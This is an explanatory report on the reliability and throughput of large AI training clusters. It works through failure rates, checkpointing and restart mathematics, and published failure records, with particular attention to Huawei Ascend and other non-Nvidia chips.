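# Training frontier AI models on Chinese and other non-Nvidia chips: failure rates, throughput and the pace of development

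## How a large model is trained on thousands of chips

Developers train large AI models on clusters of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI. Training a leading model takes thousands of them working together for weeks or months. Most of these accelerators come from the US company Nvidia, whose chips are called GPUs because they began as graphics processors. Google trains on TPUs, which it designs itself. Chinese developers have mostly relied on Nvidia too. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that over 90% of the 130 Chinese language models they studied, released between 2017 and 2024, were trained on Western hardware.

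The first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. By mid-2026, the delivery company Meituan had reported training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham (2026) judges the claim technically feasible in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. US export controls limit China's access to Nvidia's best chips, so Chinese developers have had to test what domestic chips can do. Large US companies can buy Nvidia's best chips, but they want alternatives to a single dominant supplier.

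### One step across a cluster

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in a long series of small steps. In each step, the cluster runs a new batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, works backwards to find how each parameter should change (these changes are the gradients), and applies the changes.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its 405-billion-parameter model, gives enough detail to follow one such step. For most of pre-training Meta used up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs, and at full size each batch held 16 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The GPUs were split into 128 groups of 128. In this arrangement, called data parallelism, each group ran the same model on a different share of the batch, 16 passages of 8,192 tokens each, and the groups combined their gradients at the end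 of the step.

A 405-billion-parameter model does not fit on one GPU, so Meta also had to divide it among the GPUs in each group. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers, in this case into 16 stages that each pass their results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the layers themselves, so that several chips each multiply one part of the same large matrix. Meta split each layer across the eight GPUs of a single server, so each group had 8 × 16 = 128 GPUs.

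Many newer models are mixture-of-experts models, which replace part of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a token uses are called active parameters, and they can be a small part of the total. Beam, a model from the developer Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). These models need a further division, expert parallelism, which *MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training speed, defines as placing different experts on different chips. Tokens then have to travel to the chips that hold their experts, and the results have to travel back.

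These schemes differ in how often the chips must communicate. Tensor-parallel chips exchange results inside every layer, while data-parallel groups can wait for the end of the step. Developers therefore put the chips that communicate most often closest together. In the Meta network described in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), a message between racks takes seven times as long as one within a rack, and a message between buildings thirty times as long. A superpod avoids some of this delay by joining many machines with links much faster than the ordinary network between groups. Huawei's Atlas 900 A3 connects up to 384 of the company's Ascend 910C chips in this way, according to a 2025 keynote by the Huawei executive Eric Xu (*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*).

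At the speed Meta reported, a full-size Llama 3 step would take about six seconds, and the training schedule had 1.2 million steps. No group can begin the next step until the gradients from all the others have arrived, so the slowest chip limits the speed of all 16,384. Engineers call a slow chip or link a straggler. Stragglers are hard to find because they still work. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in training clusters, cites a production study in which components that had slowed without failing delayed large jobs by a factor of 1.34 on average.

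### Why one dead machine can stop the job

Each machine holds part of the model, so when one fails, the next pipeline stage stops receiving its results and the other groups stop receiving its gradients. Within moments the whole cluster is idle. The job usually cannot continue without the missing machine. Salpekar and colleagues explain that the communication software typically fixes its list of members at the start, so every machine has to reconnect and reload the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. The cluster must then repeat all the training it had done since that checkpoint.

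Before a job can recover, engineers or software must identify which machine failed. This is difficult because thousands of chips stall at once and all show the same symptom. A wrong guess can mean restarting the job on the faulty machine or removing a healthy one. On newer hardware, the wait may be long. Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025), which covers training on what it calls "early-life" accelerators, describes jobs that hung for more than 30 minutes before the communication software timed out.

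Training is fragile because it is synchronous, and most large systems still require every GPU to be working at once. Developers can relax this requirement. Salpekar and colleagues built a system for about 100,000 GPUs in which a failure takes only one data-parallel group offline while the others continue.

### What "trained on" can mean

Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model starts from random weights and learns from trillions of tokens. Post-training covers the later stages, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

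Pre-training and reinforcement learning make different demands on hardware. Pre-training is the synchronized process described above. In reinforcement learning, as Cunningham points out, most of the time goes into generating attempts, which independent copies of the model can do without waiting for one another.

Post-training used to take much less computing than pre-training, and often still does, but for Reflection's Beam model it took roughly twice as many chip-days. Reflection pre-trained Beam for 21.9 days on 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, then ran reinforcement learning for about four weeks on some 10,500. During reinforcement learning, however, between 3.9 and 5.4 GPUs were running the model to produce attempts for each one that updated it, so only about 1,600 to 2,100 GPUs had to train in step.

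Post-training a model on Huawei chips is therefore real evidence of what the chips can do, but it does not show that thousands of them can stay synchronized for weeks. Announcements often don't specify which stage of training used the chips. When DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei announced that its chips supported the model, and Reuters later reported that the chips had been used for some of the training. Cunningham notes that Huawei's statement did not specify which part.

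The stronger claim, full-process training, means that pre-training from random weights and all later stages ran on one kind of hardware. It covers only the run that produced the model. Developers first test designs and data on smaller models, and Cunningham thinks the final run may use a fifth or less of a programme's total compute. A model could therefore meet the definition even if most of the experiments behind it ran on Nvidia chips.

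### Measuring speed

Accelerator makers advertise a peak speed in floating-point operations (FLOPs), single additions or multiplications, per second. A teraflop per second (TFLOP/s) is a trillion of them. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of that peak which a training run turns into the arithmetic the model needs:

$$\text{MFU} = \frac{6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{tokens per second}}{\text{number of chips} \times \text{peak FLOPs per second per chip}}$$

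The factor of six is approximate. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass.

Suppose 1,000 chips, each with a peak of 400 TFLOP/s, train a model with 20 billion active parameters at a million tokens per second. The model needs 6 × 20 billion × 1 million = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. The chips' combined peak is 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the MFU is 30%.

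No training run gets near 100% of its chips' peak speed. Chips wait for data and for each other, and some cannot sustain their top speed. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (2026), a study of training on AMD hardware, attributes changes in clock speed to power limits under sustained heavy arithmetic. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which an H100 doing nothing but large matrix multiplications reached 70–75% of its peak. The 38–43% that Meta reported for Llama 3 looks respectable compared with that.

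MFU figures from different sources aren't fully comparable because the sources count a model's computation differently. The short formula leaves out the computation for attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to one another. That computation grows with the length of the text. Some tools include it, such as the one in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026). For GPUs, that tool estimates the work from a description of the model's architecture, while for TPUs it adds up the operation counts that Google's compiler records.

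The choice of peak affects the score even more. Chips calculate faster with numbers stored in fewer bits, and on Huawei's newest accelerators the 8-bit peak is about twice the 16-bit peak. The same run could score 40% or 20%, depending on whether its developer divides by the 16-bit or the 8-bit peak.

### Measuring reliability

MFU usually describes a cluster only while it is running. Goodput, which some papers call effective training time, is the share of elapsed time that produces training progress the developer keeps. Meta reported more than 90% for Llama 3. The two measures multiply, so a cluster with an MFU of 30% and a goodput of 50% delivers 15% of its theoretical peak over the whole elapsed time.

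Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average running time between interruptions, and the daily failure rate is the number of failures per day. Either can refer to one chip, one machine or a whole job, and the values differ enormously depending on which is meant.

Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs. At that rate, a single server is interrupted about once every 435 days. If each server has eight GPUs, as in Meta's Llama 3 cluster, the job needs about 4,000 servers and is interrupted about nine times a day, which gives a mean time between failures (MTBF) of about 2.6 hours.

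Ignoring this can turn a comparison upside down. In the early months of its cluster of newer accelerators, Microsoft counted an average of 5.52 disruptions a day, fewer than Meta's nine. Microsoft's cluster, however, had only a little over 1,600 accelerators. Per accelerator its rate was about twelve times Meta's. (The ratio is rough, since the two companies did not count quite the same events.)

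Suppliers' figures can also be mistaken for a mean time between failures (MTBF). According to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), Huawei says its newest cloud platform has a recovery system designed to sustain training for 40 days and to restore operations within 10 minutes of a failure. Those 40 days may include any number of failures, provided that the job recovers from each.

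### The chips

The table gives theoretical peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, a common basis for comparing training chips. The figures for Nvidia, AMD and Biren, and the speeds of the Ascend 910B and 910C, come from Blablová and Rahman. The Ascend 950 figures are for the fastest version of each variant and come from *ascend 910*, an online reference page that draws on Huawei's technical documents.

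| Chip | 16-bit peak (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Main software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 80 or 96 | CUDA |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 192 | CUDA |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 288 | CUDA |
| Google TPU | – | – | XLA |
| Amazon Trainium | – | – | Neuron |
| AMD Instinct MI300X | 1,307 | 192 | ROCm |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 376 | 64 | CANN, MindSpore |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 128 | CANN, MindSpore |
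| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 486 | 128 | CANN, MindSpore |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 547 | 144 | CANN, MindSpore |
| Biren BR100 | 1,024 | 64 | Biren's own |

The dashes appear because Blablová and Rahman's comparison does not cover Google's or Amazon's chips. They list 32 GB of memory for the 910B, but Cunningham's figure of 64 GB is more plausible because a 910C combines two 910Bs and has 128 GB.

The table shows that Huawei's newest chips are slower than the 910C. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that Huawei shrank the silicon from two pieces of about 665 square millimetres to two of about 400, probably because smaller pieces are less likely to contain a defect. The 950 adds support for FP8, an 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses to train its models and that the 910C does not handle natively. In that format the 950 reaches about 1,000 TFLOP/s, roughly half the speed of an H100, which Nvidia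 began shipping in 2022.

The two variants of the 950 differ mainly in memory. Huawei designed the 950DT for training, among other uses, and its memory bandwidth is 4 terabytes per second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR. The name "Ascend 950" alone in an announcement doesn't identify the variant. Huawei's cloud service based on the 950 went on sale in China on September 30, 2026 and abroad on November 30.

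Software may matter as much as any number in the table. Nvidia introduced CUDA, the software layer that lets programs use its chips, twelve years before Huawei introduced its equivalent, CANN, and most AI code is written for CUDA. Developers often describe CANN as unstable and poorly documented, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to help them move their training code to CANN.

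Each of China's smaller chipmakers also has its own software system. Cambricon shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025, according to Cunningham, while Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 that year. Iluvatar CoreX had reportedly delivered about 52,000 by mid-2025, and Biren has disclosed that more than 10,000 of its GPUs are in use. Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and Enflame also sell AI chips. Biren's BR100 has strong specifications, but export restrictions cut off its manufacturing and it never reached volume production.

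Chip counts can be ambiguous because "chip" can mean a die, which is a single piece of silicon, or a package, the finished device that may hold several dies. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) describes the 910C as two 910B chips in one package, and its peak speed is exactly double the 910B's. A full Atlas 900 A3 superpod therefore contains 384 chips if you count packages, or 768 if you count dies. Supply estimates have the same problem. Blablová and Rahman mention an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made over 2 million 910B dies for Huawei through intermediaries, enough for 2 million 910Bs or 1 million 910Cs.

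## What theory says about failures and speed in large clusters

A training run needs a certain amount of arithmetic, and one equation relates it to the cluster that supplies it:

$$C = N \times P \times \text{MFU} \times G \times T$$

Here C is the training compute in FLOPs, N the number of chips, P each chip's peak speed, G the goodput and T the elapsed time. The equation follows from the definitions of MFU and goodput. Llama 3's figures roughly fit it. At an MFU of 41% and a goodput of 90%, 16,384 GPUs, each with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, would do 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 72 days. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis of possible constraints on AI scaling says the run lasted 72 days and used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs.

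A developer with slower chips can therefore reach the same compute by using more of them or by training for longer. But adding chips makes failures more frequent, which lowers goodput, and increases communication, which lowers MFU.

### How often a large job fails

Suppose a chip runs for m hours on average between failures. N such chips produce N/m failures an hour between them. If every failure stops the job, the job's mean time between failures (MTBF) is

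$$M = \frac{m}{N}$$

Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013) prove in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* that this holds whatever statistical pattern a single component's failures follow.

Llama 3's training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or about one per GPU every 50,000 hours (nearly six years). This counts every interruption as a GPU failure, including those that software bugs and network faults caused. Microsoft's early-life accelerators did much worse. *SIGMA* reports a median of 2.67 hours between failures for jobs on more than 1,440 of them. If failures arrive at random at a constant rate, the mean is the median divided by 0.69, which gives about 5,500 hours per accelerator. The true figure may be higher, because some jobs used up to 2,048 accelerators and many failed in their first 20 minutes, which lowers the median more than the mean.

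At 50,000 chips, about the size of the cluster that Meituan reported using for its LongCat-2.0 model, a job would fail about once an hour with Llama 3's reliability and every five to seven minutes with the early-life accelerators' reliability. The second figure is a stand-in for immature hardware, and Chinese chips may do better or worse.

Extrapolating this far is risky. Meta's *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that failures on one research cluster followed the 1/N rule closely for jobs of 32 to 4,096 GPUs. But m varied, with 6.5 failures per 1,000 machine-days on one cluster and 2.34 on the other. Over a year, the first cluster's rate moved between about 2.5 and 17.5.

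Using the rule to extrapolate from one of Meta's larger jobs to another also gives a poor estimate. At the rate that Salpekar and colleagues report for about 32,000 GPUs, a job on 100,000 should fail every 50 minutes, or once per 83,000 GPU-hours. They put the actual figure at 18 minutes, or once per 30,000 GPU-hours, so the extrapolation is wrong by almost a factor of three. Newer equipment or the larger network could explain the difference.

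### How often to save

Saving checkpoints more often takes more time away from training but reduces the work that has to be repeated after each failure. Let s be the time each save delays training, τ the training time between saves, and r the restart time, from the failure until training resumes.

Saving takes a share s/τ of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves, so it destroys τ/2 of work, and this happens once every M. Each failure also costs a restart. The share of time lost is therefore approximately

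$$L = \frac{s}{\tau} + \frac{\tau}{2M} + \frac{r}{M}$$

The first term falls as τ grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to τ to zero gives −s/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, and so

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{2sM} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L^* = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{M}} + \frac{r}{M}$$

Engineers call this the Young–Daly interval, after J. W. Young, who published it in 1974, and J. T. Daly, who later refined it. The restart term doesn't contain τ, so changing the checkpoint interval can't reduce it.

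With Llama 3's reliability, the 50,000-chip cluster has an M of 60 minutes. If a save takes 30 seconds and a restart takes four minutes, the best interval between saves is 7.7 minutes. Saving and repeated work then each take about 6.5% of the time, restarts take 6.7%, and goodput is about 80%.

The exact checkpoint interval matters little. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) derives a version of the formula that accounts for the restart, and in this example it lengthens the interval only to 8.5 minutes. The definition of save time matters more. The paper counts only the time training has to stop, because a checkpoint can take minutes to write in the background while holding up training for seconds. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) covers intermediate cases, in which a save partly overlaps with training and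 slows it down.

### Where the approximation breaks down

The derivation assumes that saves and restarts are short compared with the time between failures, and that two failures rarely fall in the same interval. Aupy and colleagues suggest keeping the interval below 27% of the job's MTBF, so that only about 3% of intervals contain more than one failure. They also point out that the approximation always fails beyond some cluster size, however reliable the individual chips are.

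The early-life cluster is well beyond it. With a failure every seven minutes, 30-second saves and ten-minute restarts, the formula gives a loss of 181% of the cluster's time.

For failures that arrive at random at a constant rate, Aupy and colleagues give an exact expression for the expected length of a run. If failures can also strike during saves and restarts, it implies a goodput of

$$G = e^{-r/M} \times \frac{\tau}{M\left(e^{(\tau+s)/M}-1\right)}$$

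The factor e^(−r/M) is the probability that the cluster has gone at least r minutes without a failure. A cluster that has failed within the last r minutes is still restarting. The table applies this expression to the 50,000-chip cluster, using the best interval in each case.

| Save time | Restart time | Goodput, failure every 60 min | Goodput, failure every 7 min | Goodput, failure every 5 min |
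|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 1 min | 95% | 78% | 72% |
| 2.5 s | 4 min | 90% | 51% | 39% |
| 2.5 s | 10 min | 82% | 21% | 12% |
| 30 s | 1 min | 86% | 58% | 51% |
| 30 s | 4 min | 82% | 38% | 28% |
| 30 s | 10 min | 74% | 16% | 8% |
| 5 min | 10 min | 55% | 5% | 2% |

These times are realistic. Epoch AI estimates that a save took 2.5 seconds for Llama 3, while saves on Meta's research clusters took about five minutes. In *MoFa*, recoveries on a cluster of thousands of GPUs took between 141 and 307 seconds, depending on how much of the job had to restart, and averaged just under four minutes. Meta needed ten minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Microsoft at first needed two and a half hours, but cut this to roughly ten minutes after several months of automating the process.

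On the reliable cluster, most of the time remains usable even with poor engineering. On the early-life cluster, goodput depends almost entirely on the restart time. Cutting it from ten minutes to one, with fast saves, raises goodput from 12–21% to 72–78%.

### Slower chips need larger clusters

If a chip does half as much useful arithmetic per second as a competing chip, a developer needs twice as many to match a cluster of the competing chips, and the job fails twice as often even if the individual chips are equally reliable. If they are also less reliable, the two effects multiply.

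The 50,000 early-life chips would have the same nominal speed as 25,000 chips that are each twice as fast. If the faster chips were as reliable as Llama 3's, their cluster would fail every two hours and achieve a goodput of 94%, assuming 2.5-second saves and four-minute restarts. Under the same assumptions, the early-life cluster would achieve 39–51%, so it would train at about half the speed.

The obvious remedy is to buy still more chips, but this works only up to a point. Ignoring saves and repeated work, the cluster's progress is proportional to

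$$N \times e^{-rN/m}$$

which is greatest when N = m/r. Beyond that size, each added chip costs more in failures than it contributes in arithmetic, and training slows down. For the early-life chips with four-minute restarts, the peak comes at about 58,000 to 83,000 chips. Even there, the cluster does only as much work as 21,000 to 31,000 chips that never fail. Matching the faster cluster would take the equivalent of about 47,000, so no number of these chips would be enough unless the developer made them more reliable or restarted them faster. With ten-minute restarts, the peak comes at only 23,000 to 33,000 chips, and the 50,000-chip cluster would train faster if its owner switched part of it off.

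More chips also mean more communication. Developers can't enlarge the batch indefinitely, and if they keep it fixed, each data-parallel group has less to compute in a step but just as many gradients to exchange. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that MFU fell from 43% to 41% for this reason when Meta doubled its cluster from 8,000 to 16,000 GPUs. *MoFa* simulated the same model on clusters of up to 8,192 GPUs and found that they retained only 83% of ideal scaling in the best case, because the exchange of gradients could not completely overlap with computation. Using two to four times as many chips therefore causes a further loss, though a modest one compared with what frequent failures can cause.

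### Epoch AI's case that failures will not limit cluster size

In Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* (2024), Erben and Ege Erdil argue that failures won't stop clusters from growing to millions of GPUs. They assume that each GPU runs for an average of 50,000 hours between failures, based on the Llama 3 record. A full checkpoint of Llama 3 is 4,860 GB, which Meta's storage system could write in about 2.5 seconds. Under the Young–Daly formula, the best interval between saves is then four minutes, with an expected loss of 2.1% of training time.

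Erben and Erdil next calculate how large a cluster would have to be for failures to occur as fast as the cluster could save checkpoints. Dividing 50,000 hours by 2.5 seconds gives about 70 million GPUs.

Saving checkpoints to other GPUs' memory raises the limit further. Each GPU copies its part of the training state to several others, and when a machine fails, a spare replaces it and reads the state from a surviving copy. Google described a similar method for its Gemini models. Llama 3's checkpoints took only about 4 GB per GPU, and each GPU has 80 GB of memory, so there is room for the copies. Sending four copies over a 400-gigabit-per-second link takes 0.32 seconds, which raises the limit to about 560 million GPUs.

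The copies don't help if all of them are lost at once, but this is extremely unlikely when failures are independent. In Epoch AI's model of a 60-day run on 1,000 GPUs, a third copy reduces the expected number of such losses by a factor of about four million.

A developer with tens of millions of GPUs would train a much larger model than Llama 3, so Erben and Erdil also let the model grow with the cluster. They assume that developers increase parameters and training data in proportion, so the checkpoint grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs. The limit is then at least 94 billion GPUs, which is effectively no limit. A million-GPU cluster would also need few spare machines. It would lose about 20 machines an hour, and if each took a day to replace, 480 spares would be enough, less than 0.4% of the total.

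Erben and Erdil's loss formula covers saving and repeated work but omits restart time, although they separately estimate that Llama 3 needed about five minutes to recover. Including this time would raise the loss from 2.1% to almost 5%. In larger clusters, restarts account for most of the loss. By the m/r rule, with five-minute restarts, adding GPUs becomes counterproductive beyond 600,000 rather than 70 million. At 70 million, the job would fail every 2.5 seconds, so training could continue only if restarts took a second or two.

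This omission makes a large difference for the early-life chips. Epoch AI's test still allows 5.5 to 8 million of them, but the restart rule allows only 23,000 to 33,000 if each restart takes ten minutes.

### How fast a restart can be

Spare machines and checkpoints in memory shorten restarts. Salpekar and colleagues found that keeping spares ready saved up to five minutes that would otherwise go to finding replacements. The time for fetching the checkpoint and other loading hardly grew with scale. But two other delays remained that faster checkpoints would not have removed. Setting up the communication links took 17 seconds on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, and the first training step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds.

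Meta calculated that if training failed every 18 minutes and each restart took ten minutes, it would make progress only 44% of the time. This assumes evenly spaced failures. If failures came at random, some would occur during a restart, and the figure would be about 57%, before subtracting time lost to saving and repeating work.

To avoid restarting every GPU after a failure, Meta divided 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, or replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts, then copies the current state from a healthy replica. Meta estimates that each 18-minute cycle has eight minutes with all replicas running, seven with 11 of the 12 running and three with training stopped, for an average of 80% of full throughput.

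That estimate rests on a single short experiment. The failure stalled the cluster for about three minutes, and the replica's return stalled it for another 100 seconds, so the three-minute total appears to assume two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale. Still, the same arrangement would help an unreliable cluster even more. If the 50,000 early-life chips ran as 12 replicas with the same delays, goodput would be roughly 45–60%, compared with at most 24% if each failure required a ten-minute restart of the whole job.

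### Correlated faults and slow diagnosis

Failures are often not independent. A power fault can disable a whole rack, including neighbouring machines that hold copies of one another's state. Erben and Erdil acknowledge this and propose also keeping an occasional checkpoint in remote storage. That seems sufficient if such events are rare, because losing a few hours of work once a month wastes less than 1% of the training time.

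Faults also concentrate in particular machines. Meta's research clusters had "lemon nodes", which repeatedly caused jobs to fail but passed the standard health checks and kept receiving new jobs. One job on 1,024 GPUs failed and restarted 35 times. The formulas assume the same odds of failure after every restart, which is too optimistic if the faulty machine is still in the cluster. But concentrated faults are easier to fix than scattered ones. By finding and removing 40 lemon nodes, Meta reduced the share of its large jobs that failed from 14% to 4%.

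r includes the time it takes to find the bad machine. *Mycroft* (2025) describes faults that halt training without an obvious alert and can leave chips idle until someone notices. If every failure on the 50,000-chip cluster caused a 30-minute hang, like those Microsoft saw on its early-life accelerators, goodput would be at most 61% with one failure an hour and at most 1.4% with one every seven minutes.

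Good software can make diagnosis fast. Meta built a tool that works out which chip is waiting for which, and it identified the right machine in 97.8% of about 1,500 deliberately injected failures. But it needs detailed records from the communication software, and engineers using a new kind of chip may have to build the equivalent themselves.

### Errors that raise no alarm

Checkpoints protect against failures that somebody notices. Silent data corruption is harder to handle because the faulty chip keeps running and returns wrong numbers. Once the groups combine their gradients, a wrong number on one chip can alter every copy of the model. Checkpoints saved after that contain the error, whether they are in storage or in memory, and extra copies don't help.

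*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) adds the detection delay, d, to the time lost to each error, which becomes τ/2 + d + r. If the delay is longer than the interval between saves, the latest checkpoint is already corrupt and the developer has to go back to an earlier one. Saxena and colleagues therefore recommend keeping several checkpoints, and find that when errors regularly take longer to detect than the Young–Daly interval, the best interval is slightly longer than the delay.

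The delay can be long. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors on its 32,000-GPU job to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) reports Google's estimate that silent corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. If each event forced a developer to discard a day's training, it would lose 7–14% of the run to silent corruption alone.

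Many events may do no harm, however. Tyagi and colleagues simulated defects in the circuits of an H100, recorded how each one distorted the chip's results, and reproduced those distortions in 7,664 small training runs. Training usually tolerated faults that occurred rarely, but faults in certain circuits, or with certain number formats, made it diverge even at moderate rates. An error in an intermediate result tends to disappear after the training step, while an error in a weight's gradient is carried into the model when the weight is updated. The runs averaged only about an hour and a half of computing, so they can't show what a faulty chip does over several months.

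New hardware makes diagnosis harder, because a sudden jump in the model's error could come from the chip, its software or the model's design. Microsoft took four days to trace one numerical bug that had spoiled less than an hour of training.

### Slow chips and links

The failure formulas do not account for slow chips or links. Either can make every training step take longer, which lowers MFU even when goodput looks perfect.

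Each training step waits for the slowest chip, and the chance that no chip is slow falls quickly as the cluster grows. If each chip has a one-in-10,000 chance of being slow at a given moment, a cluster of 1,000 chips has no slow chips 90% of the time, and a cluster of 50,000 less than 1% of the time.

Slowdowns also last longer than restarts. *MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which slowdowns from network congestion lasted 72 minutes on average. If each chip's link slowed down as often as Llama 3's GPUs failed, once in 50,000 hours, and stayed slow for 72 minutes, a 50,000-chip cluster would have an average of 1.2 slow links at any moment. It would have none only 30% of the time.

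How much a slow link delays training depends on how much of each step the chips spend waiting for data. Ferrero and colleagues simulated a communication pattern on 16 GPUs and found that slowing one GPU's link slowed the whole exchange to the speed of that link. Rerouting the traffic made the exchange up to 7.1 times as fast. In simulations of complete training runs, rerouting reduced training time by a factor of up to 4.99. Those are the most favourable cases for rerouting. A link at half speed normally makes a step much less than twice as long, because the computation takes the same time as before.

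### A limit on size and a cost in time

Training time is inversely proportional to goodput, so a run that would take 60 days without interruptions takes 67 days at a goodput of 90%. On the early-life cluster, with 2.5-second saves and four-minute restarts, the same run takes about 120 to 150 days. That is a serious delay in a fast-moving field, but it doesn't prevent the developer from finishing the model.

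A limit on size is different because a developer can't remove it by waiting longer or buying more chips. The m/r peak limits how fast a developer can train one model, but not how many it can train at once. The peak applies only to jobs that restart as a whole, and it rises when reliability improves or restarts get faster.

Developers with mature chips will probably reach other limits before failures constrain them. Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest constraint on the largest training runs in 2030, followed by the supply of chips, which it put at the equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s for a single run. It also described a latency wall at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOPs, at least tens of thousands of times the compute used to train Llama 3, beyond which a run can't finish within an acceptable time. This is because each step takes some minimum time however many chips share the work, and beyond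 a certain batch size extra data per step adds little.

A developer with early-life chips and ten-minute restarts would reach the m/r peak long before power or latency mattered. Cutting restarts to one minute would raise the peak tenfold.

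## Failure records from working clusters

A published failure rate depends partly on what the operator counts as a failure. The usual baseline is Meta's two-year-old record for Llama 3, which lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every 3.1 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the interval for the same run as 2.78 hours and describes the interruptions as hardware failures. That interval implies 466 interruptions, which is Meta's total including 47 planned stops.

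### Two Meta clusters and their alarms

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* covers 11 months on two Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 Nvidia A100s and the other with about 8,000. It defines failure more narrowly. Meta looked at jobs on more than 128 GPUs and counted a failure only when a machine stopped responding, or when a job crashed and a critical health check had raised an alarm at about the same time.

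By this measure, the larger cluster ran for about 30,000 GPU-hours per failure and the smaller one for 82,000, although the two had the same design. Technicians also replaced GPUs about three times as often in the larger cluster. Meta suggests that the larger cluster's workloads may have been harder on its GPUs.

A failure count based on health checks depends on which checks are in place. When Meta added a check, the measured failure rate often rose, because the check caught faults that had probably existed before. Temporary problems also affected the rate. A driver bug was the main cause of failures in late 2023, and in the summer of 2024 a handful of machines with bad network links raised the rate on both clusters. A rate measured over a month or two may mostly reflect one such problem.

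Hardware failures affected 0.2% of jobs on the larger cluster, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of its running time, because large jobs fail most often. The 1,024-GPU job that restarted 35 times also interrupted other jobs 548 times as it reclaimed its machines.

### ByteDance's 9,600-GPU jobs

Over three months, ByteDance's fault-handling system, ByteRobust, identified 38,236 explicit failures, which give an error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, such as hangs and slowdowns. These counts cover 778,135 jobs across a whole platform, so they are not directly comparable with the 419 failures Meta reported for Llama 3, which came from a single job. Borrill's *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) lists the two companies' figures together in its abstract, which makes ByteDance's record look about a hundred times worse.

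Two individual jobs, each run on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, allow a fairer comparison. In the first, ByteDance trained a model with more than 70 billion parameters, and ByteRobust resolved 175 incidents in three months. Excluding 20 deliberate restarts, in which engineers changed the code or data, the job failed about every 14 hours, or once per 134,000 GPU-hours. In the second, ByteDance trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion parameters, and ByteRobust resolved 125 incidents in one month. Excluding 31 deliberate restarts, that job failed about every eight hours, or once per 74,000 GPU-hours.

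The hardware was the same, so the difference probably comes largely from software. Wan and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts training needs more custom code, which makes rollbacks and restarts more likely. Software faults can look like hardware faults. A broken memory chip can cause an illegal memory access, for example, but in one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, ByteDance traced 41 of 62 such errors to its users' code.

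ByteDance reports that productive training took up to 97% of elapsed time on these jobs. The cumulative share settled at that level, then slipped when engineers introduced long-context training and the new code failed several times.

ByteRobust achieves this mainly by finding and replacing faulty machines quickly. It inspects GPUs every ten seconds and network equipment every 30, whereas the standard software would detect most of these faults only after a ten-minute timeout. It also keeps spare machines already tested and started. If the system can't identify which machine caused a hang, it removes a whole pipeline group of eight. Usually only one or two of them are faulty, but losing the other six or seven has little effect on a job with 1,200 machines.

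Once ByteRobust had located a fault, most types took less than two minutes on average to resolve, but numerical errors took 71 minutes. In one case of silent data corruption, engineers needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the faulty machines. Nvidia's diagnostic tool detects only about 70% of such faults.

### New Nvidia chips also have early faults

Reflection's record for its Beam model comes from much newer chips and is considerably worse. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, pre-training on 6,144 GB300s restarted 103 times in 21.9 days. Excluding 1.7 days when the cluster did other work, the job ran for an average of 4.7 hours, or 29,000 GPU-hours, between restarts.

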